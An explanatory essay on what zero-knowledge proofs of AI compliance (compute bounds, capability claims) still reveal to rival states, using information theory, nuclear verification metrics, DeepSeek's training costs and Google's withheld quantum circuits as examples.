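# What verified claims about AI reveal to rivals, even when the proof is perfect

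## What a zero-knowledge proof hides and what it states

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without showing them the evidence for it. Researchers in AI governance want AI developers and states to use such proofs to show that they follow a rule while keeping their models, data and code secret. Suppose a developer promises to keep its next training run below 10^26 arithmetic operations, and afterwards proves to a rival state that it did. If the proof works perfectly, the rival sees no model weights, training data or code, but it does learn that the run stayed below 10^26. Before the proof, it had only the developer's word and whatever its own intelligence service could find out. If it had feared a run three times that size, it can now rule that out and plan accordingly.

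A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a claim but still reveals that the claim is true, and sometimes that is the secret. Much of the optimism about verifying AI agreements rests on what the proof hides. According to an article in Lawfare, a US outlet on law and national security, the US and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty "without having to spill their secrets". *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the more careful claim that a check may involve no tradeoff between transparency and security if it shows compliance and reveals nothing extraneous. That is right about the evidence, but the answer is never extraneous, because getting it is the purpose of the check. A footnote in the report mentions a state that bluffs about its power and loses the bluff to an inspection. Similarly, a developer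 that has let its rivals believe it is training an enormous model loses that bluff as soon as it proves that its training compute is below a low limit, even if nothing leaks.

### Who proves what to whom

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that tries to show its compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. A rival may itself be the verifier, as when two states inspect each other, or it may learn the result from the verifier. Many modern proofs require neither arrangement, because the proof is a file that anyone can check in milliseconds to seconds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). After checking the proof itself, a rival has little reason to dismiss the claim as it would a press release.

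Most of these claims are short. A compute bound states that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, stayed under some value. A capability claim states that a model passed a threshold, such as a certain score on a test of hacking skill. A claim may also concern whether a training run is happening at all. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, an ICML 2026 conference paper, describes a way to check that a data centre is doing no frontier training while it continues to serve existing models. The developer reveals no confidential information, but a rival who hears the result still learns that this data centre is not being used to train the next model.

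### The guarantee and the simulator

Cryptographers distinguish between a public statement, x, and a private witness, w, which is the data that makes x true. For a compute limit, x might be "the training run with this fingerprint used less than 10^26 FLOP", and w would be the full record of the run. The fingerprint is a commitment, a short string computed from the data that keeps the developer from swapping in a different run later, without revealing the data itself.

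A proof system is complete if an honest prover who holds a valid w convinces the verifier, except with negligible probability. It is sound if a cheating prover can almost never convince the verifier of a false x, though most practical systems guarantee this only against provers with realistic computing power. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from the exchange beyond the truth of x.

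Cryptographers make "learns nothing" precise with an imaginary program called the simulator. In a standard illustration, Anna wants to prove to Ben, who is colour-blind, that a red ball and a green ball differ in colour. Ben holds the balls behind his back, secretly swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. So after twenty right answers, Ben believes her. He now has a list of twenty swaps or non-swaps, each with a correct answer beside it. He could have made such a list without Anna by tossing a coin twenty times and copying each result into the answer column. This home-made list is the simulator's output, and it looks just like the real one. The real list therefore cannot have taught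 Ben which ball is red, or anything else except that the balls differ, which he had to assume in order to fake the list.

In general, someone who knew only that the claim was true could have produced everything the verifier sees. The full definition also allows for a verifier who already knows something, z, about the prover. For every efficient verifier there must be a simulator S such that

View(x, w, z) ≈ S(x, z),

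where the left side is everything the verifier sees in the real exchange and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart. The witness w appears only on the left.

The claim x appears on both sides, and the simulator only has to work when x is true. So the definition compares a verifier who has seen the proof with someone who already knows that the claim is true. It does not compare the verifier with someone who doesn't know whether the claim is true, which was the rival's position before the proof.

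A rival state also has side knowledge z, such as satellite pictures, export records for chips and estimates of electricity use. Zero knowledge guarantees that the proof adds nothing to this except x, but it does not limit what the rival can infer from x and z together. Suppose the rival knows from power records that a data centre ran at full capacity for months, long enough for 4 × 10^26 operations, and then receives proof that the one declared run there used less than 10^26. It can infer that more than three quarters of the computing went on something else. No proof system prevents this inference, because it follows from the verdict and what the rival already knew. The information gained, measured in bits, depends on what the rival believed beforehand.

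Designers also choose what goes into x, and they often include more than the claim. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing the training of language models, the public statement contains the model's declared architecture, the training objective, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and the developer's claimed score. A rival who reads it learns the architecture, yet the proof still counts as zero-knowledge. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as one that reveals no "additional" information about the model or the dataset. How much such a promise protects depends on what is already public.

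### Three sources of disclosure

A rival can learn something from the verdict of a check. It can also learn from knowing that a check took place, when it happened, and which of several possible checks it was. Finally, it can learn from faults that leak information a better-built check would not. For example, the time a computer takes to answer, or the power it draws, may vary with the secret data. Cryptographers call these leaks side channels.

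Engineers can remedy faults. Baker and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the prover confirm in advance that a test can output only a word such as "pass" or "fail", which leaves an inspector very little room to smuggle out other information. But even a check that works perfectly reveals its verdict and the events surrounding it. The verdict can't be removed, because a check without one is pointless, and engineers can do little to hide from the verifier that the check happened.

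### A design for frontier training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out a design for checking very large training runs. The design covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, for dense models, which use all their parameters at every step. Its first intended use is to enforce compute thresholds like the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, where regulators now rely on developers' own reports.

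Before training, the developer publishes a hash (a scrambled digest) that binds it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training procedure. It also publishes the ceilings it promises to respect, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the developer's commitments to a real machine. During training, the developer publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step, in a chain that nobody can reorder afterwards. A device on the network cables also hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent a record of a run that never happened. In the stronger version, this device belongs to the auditor. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor reveals a random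 selection of steps, and the developer reruns them and proves that the results match the hashes. Each of these proofs also updates a running total of operations and shows that the total is still under the ceiling.

The auditor checks only a sample of the steps, so the verdict is strong evidence but not certainty. If 1 percent of the steps are wrong and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every wrong one is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. A single wrong step in a run of 100,000 would escape the same audit 99 times out of 100. Such a miss matters less for compute bounds than for other claims, because a developer who wants to hide a lot of extra computing needs a bigger model, more data or more steps, and each leaves its own traces.

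The developer keeps the weights, training data, activations, gradients, optimiser state and raw network traffic private. The developer also keeps the specification private, which contains the layer sizes, batch size, numerical precision and random seeds. The verifier sees the following:

| What the verifier sees | What a rival could work out from it |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether the claim holds |
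| The promised ceilings (FLOP, steps) and the declared type of training | The upper limit of the plan, possibly before training starts |
| The running total of FLOP in each step proof | Compute used so far |
| The number of steps and other public settings, including the training schedule | The length of the run |
| Hashes for every layer at every step | The number of layers, and whether training is going on now |
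| Hashes of the specification, dataset and starting weights | Little, unless someone can guess what went into them |
| Digests from the network device, and the device's presence | Where the cluster stands, and how often its machines exchange results |
| The dataset entries, steps, layers and values that the auditor sampled | Almost nothing, since the choice is random |
| The size of the proof | Almost nothing: the combined proof is about 200 kilobytes for any model |

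The developer promised only to stay under a ceiling, but the running total reveals the actual figure. If live checks on two consecutive days show a rise of 10^24 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100), then the developer is using about 29,000 such chips. The cryptography doesn't require this disclosure, since the developer could keep the total in the witness and prove only that it is below the ceiling. The counter gives rivals useful information without violating the formal guarantee, which covers only what lies beyond the public transcript. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and list most of the items above as "public leakage".

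They also accept that an observer can infer the number of layers and the rough scale of the model, and reply that regulators already receive both in filings. That reply works for a domestic regulator, but a rival state does not get those filings.

A hash without a secret key hides its input only while nobody can guess that input, because a verifier can hash a guess and compare the results. The design therefore mixes a secret key into the digests of network traffic. The published formula for the specification's hash has no such key, but the random seeds in the specification would give the same protection if they are long enough and stay secret. The security analysis does not cover side channels or collusion between the developer and the network device.

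### How ready the methods are

This design is still a blueprint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Of the thirteen open problems they list, the riskiest is that nobody had yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that AI chips use. If that is impossible, the protocol will need a redesign. The protocol also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), reinforcement learning after pre-training, or runs spread over several data centres. The designers say the first two are increasingly important at the frontier.

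The outlook has shifted since 2025. That year, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself, and they expected the proof to expose the model's architecture. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

Proofs of inference (running a finished model) have advanced much faster than proofs of training. In their November 2026 review, Xia and colleagues list a system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a newer one whose vendor reports 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. The largest demonstrations for training prove one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. Proving that step takes two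 to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs of training as only starting to reach the prototype stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that many verification methods, cryptographic and otherwise, are not ready to deploy at scale.

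States may therefore use other verification methods first. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes zero-knowledge proofs its "plan B", to be used if and when they mature. Its plan A is to examine samples of the records on computers cut off from every network. Other groups work with confidential computing, in which security features built into a chip run an agreed program and keep the data hidden from the chip's operators. The first method requires the parties to trust the isolation of those computers, while the second requires them to trust the chip maker. A rival learns the same thing from a compute bound verified in either way as from one verified with a zero-knowledge proof, and may learn it years earlier.

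## How much a proven compute bound reveals

A rival learns more from a verdict the less it expected that verdict. In information theory, if the rival gave a verdict probability p before seeing it (the rival's prior), the verdict carries log2(1/p) bits of information. A verdict with a prior of 1/2 carries one bit, and each further halving of the prior adds another.

Suppose a rival is 90 percent sure that a developer's latest training run used less than 10^26 operations. Proof that it did gives the rival log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits of information. The same proof would have given the rival 1 bit if it had been 50 percent sure, and 6.6 bits if it had been 1 percent sure. The table also shows how much the rival would have learned from proof that the run used at least 10^26 operations.

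| Rival's prior for "yes" | Bits from a "yes" | Bits from a "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The last column weights each answer by its probability:

H = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)).

With two possible answers, this average never exceeds one bit. A surprising answer can carry many bits, but by definition it seldom comes.

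Cryptographers sometimes say that a check reveals "one bit", meaning its yes or no answer. Condrey (2026) does so in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, which describes a system that proves from typing data that a person wrote a text. A yes or no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but that average is of little use to a developer deciding whether to publish a particular proof, because the developer already knows the answer. If its rivals think that answer has a 1-in-100 chance of being true, publishing the proof would give them 6.6 bits.

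At the other extreme, some verdicts reveal almost nothing to rivals. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, a figure that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use in their cost estimates. A proof that this run exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 would only have confirmed what Meta's figure already implied.

### From the claim to the secret

These bits measure what a rival learns about the claim. The secret that the developer wants to protect is often something else, for instance whether it has found a cheaper way to train. Call the secret X and the verdict Y. The verdict leaks nothing about the secret only if

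p(X | Y) = p(X),

which means that the observer's probabilities for the secret are the same after the verdict as before it. This is the definition of statistical independence. A developer with a cheaper training method is more likely to stay under a compute bound than a developer without one, so the method and the verdict aren't independent, and news of one changes the odds on the other.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the developer has made a breakthrough in training efficiency. The developer's new model would have a 90 percent chance of needing fewer than 10^25 operations with the breakthrough, and a 5 percent chance without it. Before seeing any proof, the rival therefore puts the probability that the model stayed under this bound at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the developer proves that it did, the rival's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough rises,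 by Bayes' rule, from 20 percent to 0.18/0.22, or 82 percent. Proof that the model exceeded the bound would have lowered the estimate to under 3 percent.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity gives about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log2 [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of secret and verdict. In the example it comes to 0.44 bits about the breakthrough. The verdict carries 0.76 bits on average about the claim itself, and the first number can never exceed the second, because the rival learns about the breakthrough only by way of the claim. *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, a computer-security paper from 2016, uses the same method for two correlated secrets. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) combines the known correlation with the channel that leaks the first secret, and so obtains the leak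 about the second. Its name for the result, collateral leakage, usually has a narrower meaning in AI verification, namely whatever a check reveals beyond its verdict.

A zero-knowledge proof does not reduce the 0.44 bits, because they come from the claim itself. Some claims cannot even be proved in zero knowledge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that there is in general no zero-knowledge proof of a claim if checking it requires questions to an outside source, such as a laboratory that has to test a secret molecule, because the verifier may have to put the secret into its own question. The paper proposes that the source sign its answers, so that the prover can ask the questions and prove the signatures valid. A compute bound mostly avoids this problem, since counting operations is an ordinary calculation on the developer's own records.

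A better design cannot reduce the disclosure about the claim to zero. Condrey proves a lower bound for checks of human authorship. Suppose an observer thinks a text is equally likely to be human or machine-written, and the check always passes genuine authors but wrongly passes 5.8 percent of machine-written texts. An observer who relies on the check will be wrong 2.9 percent of the time, which leaves at most 0.19 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty. The check must therefore have supplied at least 0.81 bits. The argument does not depend on what is being checked, so it also holds for compute bounds. A verdict that gave an undecided verifier less information than this would be too unreliable for enforcing a treaty.

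### A metric from nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for longer. Their usual answer is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that takes a secret measurement of a warhead and shows the inspector only an agreed, non-secret result, such as a green or red light. In *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, complained that the field had no way to compare such devices. They wrote that arms control lacked a "miles per gallon" figure, and asked what the metric for leakage was supposed to be.

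The same team proposed one in a companion paper. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, take the mutual information between the protected fact and the light. This depends on what the inspecting side believed beforehand, which the inspected side cannot know. So they search through every possible prior f and keep the worst result:

I*(X; Y) = max over f of I(X; Y).

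Both sides can work on the calculation together. They need to agree on what is secret and what the inspector sees, and to know how the device responds to each kind of object, which they can learn from simulations and harmless test items.

As a demonstration, Reinhardt and colleagues simulated a container in six states. A genuine item contains caesium-137 plus either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. The container may hold either genuine item, nothing, or one of three fakes: caesium alone, caesium with too much cobalt, or caesium with too much yttrium. A detector counts gamma rays in one energy band. The two genuine items give about 1,510 and 1,450 counts a second, while the fakes give 1,020, 1,750 and 1,700.

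In design A, the light shows "valid" if the count falls within a single range around the average of the two genuine rates. For some widths of that range, the light could leak nearly 0.8 bits about the second isotope, out of a total of one bit, since there are only two candidates. Design B has a separate range around each genuine rate, and it leaked a large amount at every width tested.

Under the worst-case prior, a light that doesn't display the isotope can still reveal it. Suppose a spy has told the inspectors that the container holds either the genuine yttrium item or the fake with too much cobalt. If the light shows "valid", they can conclude that the container holds the yttrium item. Inspectors without a spy, who thought all six states equally likely, would learn almost nothing about the isotope from the same light, as long as the range accepted both genuine items and excluded the fakes.

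Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that design A with a narrow range might be reasonable, because it leaks little about the isotope and still gives useful evidence that the item is genuine. But at the study's count rates, a range of one standard deviation either side would reject roughly four in ten genuine items. The researchers also warn that the result doesn't generalise, because it depends on the detector and on which fakes are possible.

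The metric has a further weakness when the check is accurate, as a proof of a compute bound should be. For any threshold, one can imagine a rival who thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the worst case is always one bit, whether the developer proves that it stayed under 10^23 operations or under 10^27. The metric is therefore useful for comparing two devices that carry out the same check, but not for choosing which claim to make. To choose a claim, the developer has to estimate what its actual rivals believe.

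### From compute to efficiency

A compute bound reveals more when rivals also know what the model can do. Suppose they believe that training a model to find software flaws as well as a good professional takes about 5 × 10^25 operations. A developer shows that its model can do this and proves that training took less than 10^25 operations. If the rivals' estimate was right for the methods they know, the developer's methods are at least five times as efficient.

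The number of bits depends on how firm the rivals' estimate was, so rivals with good models of the technology learn more from the same proof than rivals who were only guessing. Suppose the rivals' uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A result under 10^25 then lies 2.3 standard deviations below their best guess. They would have given it a probability of about 1 percent, so the proof carries 6.6 bits. With a standard deviation of a factor of five, they would have given it 16 percent, and the proof would carry 2.7 bits.

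The developer can reveal less by proving a looser ceiling. Under the firmer estimate, rivals would already have given a probability of 84 percent to a run under 10^26. Proving only that much gives them 0.25 bits of information, and it may serve the treaty just as well. The efficient developer therefore has an incentive to accept a high threshold and disclose nothing further, while a regulator who wants a low threshold is asking it to reveal more.

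Rivals also have to consider other explanations for a low number. They may have overestimated how much compute the capability requires. The developer may have trained its model on the outputs of a larger one, whose own training is not included in the claim. It may have shifted work into reinforcement learning that the claim leaves out, or it may let the finished model reason for longer before answering. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on arms control and AI, makes the last point about compute thresholds in general, noting that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run. The fivefold gain therefore applies only to the compute covered by the claim. A careful rival would give some weight to each of these possibilities, and would learn less about any one of them than the headline figure suggests.

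Even so, the inference matters to a rival that has enough chips for 2 × 10^25 operations and had dismissed the capability as needing more compute than it had. The rival still doesn't know the method, but it now has a reason to look for one.

### From compute to chips and money

Compute, time and the number of chips are tied together by simple arithmetic. If a run used C operations over t seconds, and each chip performed r useful operations a second, then the number of chips was

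N = C / (r × t).

Suppose a run used 10^26 operations and took 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, it needed about 32,000 chips. The assumed rate is the weak point, since 3 × 10^14 would give about 43,000 chips and 5 × 10^14 about 26,000. A rival that knows which chips the developer buys can narrow this range.

Llama 3.1 405B is a real test of the formula because Meta published both the compute and the number of chips, 16,384 Nvidia H100s. At the same assumed rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations on that many chips would take 67 days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for such a run. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $160 million to $320 million. A rival who knows a run's compute and duration can therefore estimate both the size of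 the developer's cluster and its budget.

A proven bound reveals less than an exact figure because it only sets an upper limit. If a rival knows that a training run stayed under 10^26 operations and lasted 90 days, it can conclude that the developer used at most about 32,000 chips, assuming each performed 4×10^14 operations per second. The run might have used half as many. The limit also doesn't cover chips that the developer was using for other work.

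The exact number of operations in a run would reveal far more than proof that it stayed under a limit. Suppose a rival knew only that the run used between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and considered each tenfold step within that range equally likely. Proof that the run stayed under 10^26 would give the rival 0.6 bits of information. Learning the total to within 10 percent would narrow it to one of about 72 intervals, giving the rival 6.2 bits. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues currently includes a running total of operations in the public part of the proof, and this difference is a strong reason to keep it out.

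States would worry about the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Daley writes that a monitor checking whether a run stayed below a threshold might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. Most of that would come from inspection data, such as chip inventories and network traffic, which a zero-knowledge proof could hide from the monitor. But a verdict can also reveal more later. Daley warns that a monitored party has to allow for what an adversary may infer from stored data with future systems. If a rival keeps a proof of a compute total and later obtains the site's electricity records, it can work out the size of the cluster years after the developer judged the proof harmless.

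### DeepSeek's training costs

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed, without proof, how much compute it had used to train its model DeepSeek-V3, and the disclosure drew wide public attention. Its technical report put the training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that these figures excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also gave the size of the cluster (2,048 chips), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the number of parameters the model uses for each token (37 billion).

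A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took, yet DeepSeek reported better scores than Llama's on most benchmarks. Rivals could infer from these figures that DeepSeek trained its model more efficiently, and the compute gap is larger than the fivefold one in the example above.

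Outsiders could check that the figures were consistent. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.788 million chip-hours requires 3.3 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, a believable rate for that hardware. This is weak evidence, since anyone inventing a number of hours would have chosen a believable one. Some commentators in the US suspected that DeepSeek had many more chips than it admitted. A zero-knowledge proof could have proved how much computing the declared run used, but not how many other chips DeepSeek owned or how much it had spent on earlier experiments.

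On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Investors feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips than planned.

The fall in Nvidia's share price can't be attributed to the compute figures alone, because they had been public for a month. In the meantime DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and its app had risen to the top of Apple's US download chart. The low cost alarmed people once they had seen what the models could do, so we can't tell how much of the fall each piece of news caused. Investors' inference that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips was also shaky. Cheaper training can lead developers to train more and serve more users, which takes more chips, and Nvidia's shares recovered within months.

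### Measures that leave the verdict out

Researchers have begun to apply mutual information to AI verification itself, and their numbers are easy to misread. Everything a verifier sees consists of the verdict Y and the rest of the exchange, T. The total disclosure about a secret X splits exactly into two parts:

I(X; Y, T) = I(X; Y) + I(X; T | Y).

The first term measures what someone can infer from the verdict. The second term is the collateral leakage, measured as conditional mutual information, which is the average number of bits that the rest of the exchange adds for someone who already knows the verdict. An engineer can reduce the second term to zero, and truthfully report that a check has no collateral leakage, without reducing the first. In the breakthrough example, a perfect proof would have no collateral leakage and still raise the rival's suspicion from 20 to 82 percent.

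In 2026 zkSecurity, which tracks news in cryptography, listed a paper that measures collateral leakage in AI verification by conditional mutual information and uses Groth16, a compact type of zero-knowledge proof. Groth16 suits this work partly because its proofs are small and quick to check, at 256 bytes and about 8 milliseconds in Condrey's system. With an honest setup, such a proof also looks statistically the same whatever the secret is, once the public statement is fixed, so it adds nothing to the second term. The public statement can still reveal information. If it includes the model's architecture along with the verdict, a measure that takes the whole statement as given won't count the architecture as leakage.

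Daley describes work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He regards it as a demonstration of method and says it does not establish that a whole monitoring regime could separate the compliance signal from the secrets when the adversary is a state. That seems right, since a state can combine the results of many checks with its own intelligence, and measuring leakage one task at a time does not capture what it could learn that way.

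Other measures use a different baseline. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a judge who decides which of them is right. It measures what the messages reveal beyond the original task, including what the outcome reveals. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the information revealed by accurate arguments grows at least in proportion to the length of the debate before leveling off. An exchange that breaks off early can also reveal information.

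Mutual information can also overstate a leak, because it ignores how hard a calculation is. An observer with unlimited computing power could use the hash of a secret file to rule out nearly every other candidate for the file. Mutual information may therefore count a 256-bit hash as a leak of up to 256 bits, even though a real rival with no hope of guessing the file learns nothing from it. For proofs that publish many hashes, as designs for checking training runs do, the measured leak could look alarming when the practical leak is close to zero.

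### Bits and harm

These measures don't show how much damage a disclosure does. Someone with no idea of the answer gains one bit of information by learning whether a model has an even or an odd number of layers. They also gain one bit by learning whether a rival's most feared model has finished training, but no developer would consider the two disclosures equally damaging.

One better measure is how much the information is worth to whoever receives it. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* uses gain functions, which score an observer's guess by what the observer gains from acting on it. Suppose the rival in the breakthrough example is considering a crash programme that would gain it $3 billion if the breakthrough is real and lose it $1 billion if not. With a 20 percent chance that the breakthrough is real, the programme has an expected loss of $200 million, so the rival stays out.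 After a "yes" it goes ahead, and expects to gain about $2.3 billion. A "yes" comes 22 percent of the time, so the check is worth about $500 million to the rival on average. If the rival were going ahead whatever the answer, the check would be worth nothing to it, although the mutual information would still be 0.44 bits.

To use this method, a developer needs to know its rivals' plans and payoffs, which are harder to estimate than their beliefs about compute. It also has to count a verdict's benefits, since a rival that learns there was no giant training run may call off a programme that would have endangered both sides. Nuclear safeguards have an easier starting point. As Bonin and colleagues explain, the International Atomic Energy Agency measures diverted material against a "significant quantity", the minimum needed for an explosive device, and bases its detection deadlines on how long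 it would take to turn the material into a weapon. Both standards come from the physics of the bomb and are the same for every country, whereas the harm from a compute verdict depends on which rival hears it and what that rival can still change.

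## What a rival learns from proof that a capability exists

Proof that a capability exists is evidence about what rivals could achieve, as well as about the developer. If a developer proves that one of its models can break into well-defended networks, rivals learn that such a model is possible with today's methods and hardware, and they can set out to build one. Proof of a compute bound is mostly evidence about the developer. A rival that learns a training run stayed under 10^26 operations may change its view of the developer's plans, but it can rarely use the fact in its own work.

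The two kinds of claim overlap. In the earlier example of a model trained with a fifth of the expected compute, the bound on compute was valuable to rivals because they already knew about the model's skill. From the two facts together, they could conclude that the skill can be trained with much less compute than expected.

Knowing that a capability exists matters most to a rival that keeps failing to reproduce it. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some method exists, and that each year of work has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it does. After one fruitless year the laboratory should lower its estimate that the method exists to 33 percent, after two to 20 percent and after three to 11 percent. Eventually it would sensibly stop. Proof at the start would have given the laboratory only one bit of information, raising its estimate from 50 to 100 percent. But the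 estimate would then stay at 100 percent, and the laboratory would conclude from each failed year only that it had been looking in the wrong place, so it could keep the research programme going for years.

### Google's hidden circuits

The clearest test so far comes from quantum computing. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, electronic passports and much web traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm, which works out a secret key from the matching public one. Nobody has built such a computer, so researchers estimate how big it would have to be. They count the logical (error-corrected) qubits that make up its memory and the Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine its running time.

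At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Of the designs published before then, the one with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and more than twice as many qubits. The team, most of it at Google, had always published its circuits before, but this time it withheld them and published a zero-knowledge proof that they existed. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained that the proof lets others check the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

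Google wanted the claim itself to spread. The paper warns that people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off replacing vulnerable cryptography. The announcement was meant to redirect defenders' efforts, but Google could not keep competing researchers from reading it too.

Google kept secret the circuit behind the proof, a list of operations that adds two points on the elliptic curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. Shor's algorithm repeats this step 28 times, and it accounts for most of the computation. The public statement is that Google has such a circuit, within a stated size, that gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. A program derives the inputs from the circuit, so Google could not simply pick easy ones. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the statement reveals two features of the design, an ordinary reversible calculation run in quantum superposition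 and a standard shortcut called windowed arithmetic. They considered neither surprising, since other recent designs share both.

The size of the circuit was more useful to a competitor. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an April blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example. One well-known way of doing the division inside point addition takes about 512 extra qubits to keep the calculation reversible, as quantum computers require. Google's smaller circuit had only 1,175 qubits in all, so if it used this method, Google must have found a way around the overhead. Anyone who knew the literature could see that the division was the step to work on.

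On 1 June, 63 days after Google's paper appeared, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, set out open circuits of nearly the same size. André Schrottenloher works in Rennes at Inria, the French national research institute for computing. His preprint compares the two sets of circuits for a single point addition:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
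|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2^21.36 (2.7 million) |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2^21.19 (2.4 million) |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2^21.00 (2.1 million) |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 2^20.83 (1.9 million) |

His circuits use about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and about 10 percent fewer gates. To divide, he runs Euclid's algorithm on one pair of numbers and keeps only a compact record of its decisions. He then replays the record on a second pair to get the result. The record takes about 2.12 qubits per bit of the numbers and the second pair takes 2, so the design needs at least 4.12 qubits per bit. His version uses about 4.36. Google had announced that its circuits needed roughly 4.5, so anyone who tried this approach could tell from the total that they were close.

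Schrottenloher did not break the proof. Its zero-knowledge guarantee held, and Google's advantage disappeared anyway.

### Why the secret did not last

Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement and co-wrote its paper, responded in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) on the day the preprint came out. He congratulates Schrottenloher, admits that the team had not expected the secret to last the year, and gives three reasons why hiding research behind such proofs tends to fail.

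Announcing a solution and refusing to share it draws attention to the problem. In a field as small as quantum computing, Gidney thinks the curiosity this creates could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He points to a public point-addition challenge that others were setting up as a direct result of the paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this task in which more than 100 people took part with their AI agents. By 26 July they had a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, though for a slightly easier version of the task. A variant that fits Shor's algorithm took 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, both below Google's figures. This is good evidence for the effect of attention, but by then the contestants could also read Schrottenloher's open design.

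Claims like Google's are also unusually well suited to AI agents that search for solutions by trial and error. Such an agent needs a program that checks its attempts, and a prover needs the same kind of program to prove a claim in zero knowledge. Google had published its checking program along with the proof.

Gidney's next reason is that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. He cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. The story illustrates the failed-search calculation above, since Dantzig had no reason to suspect he might be wasting his time.

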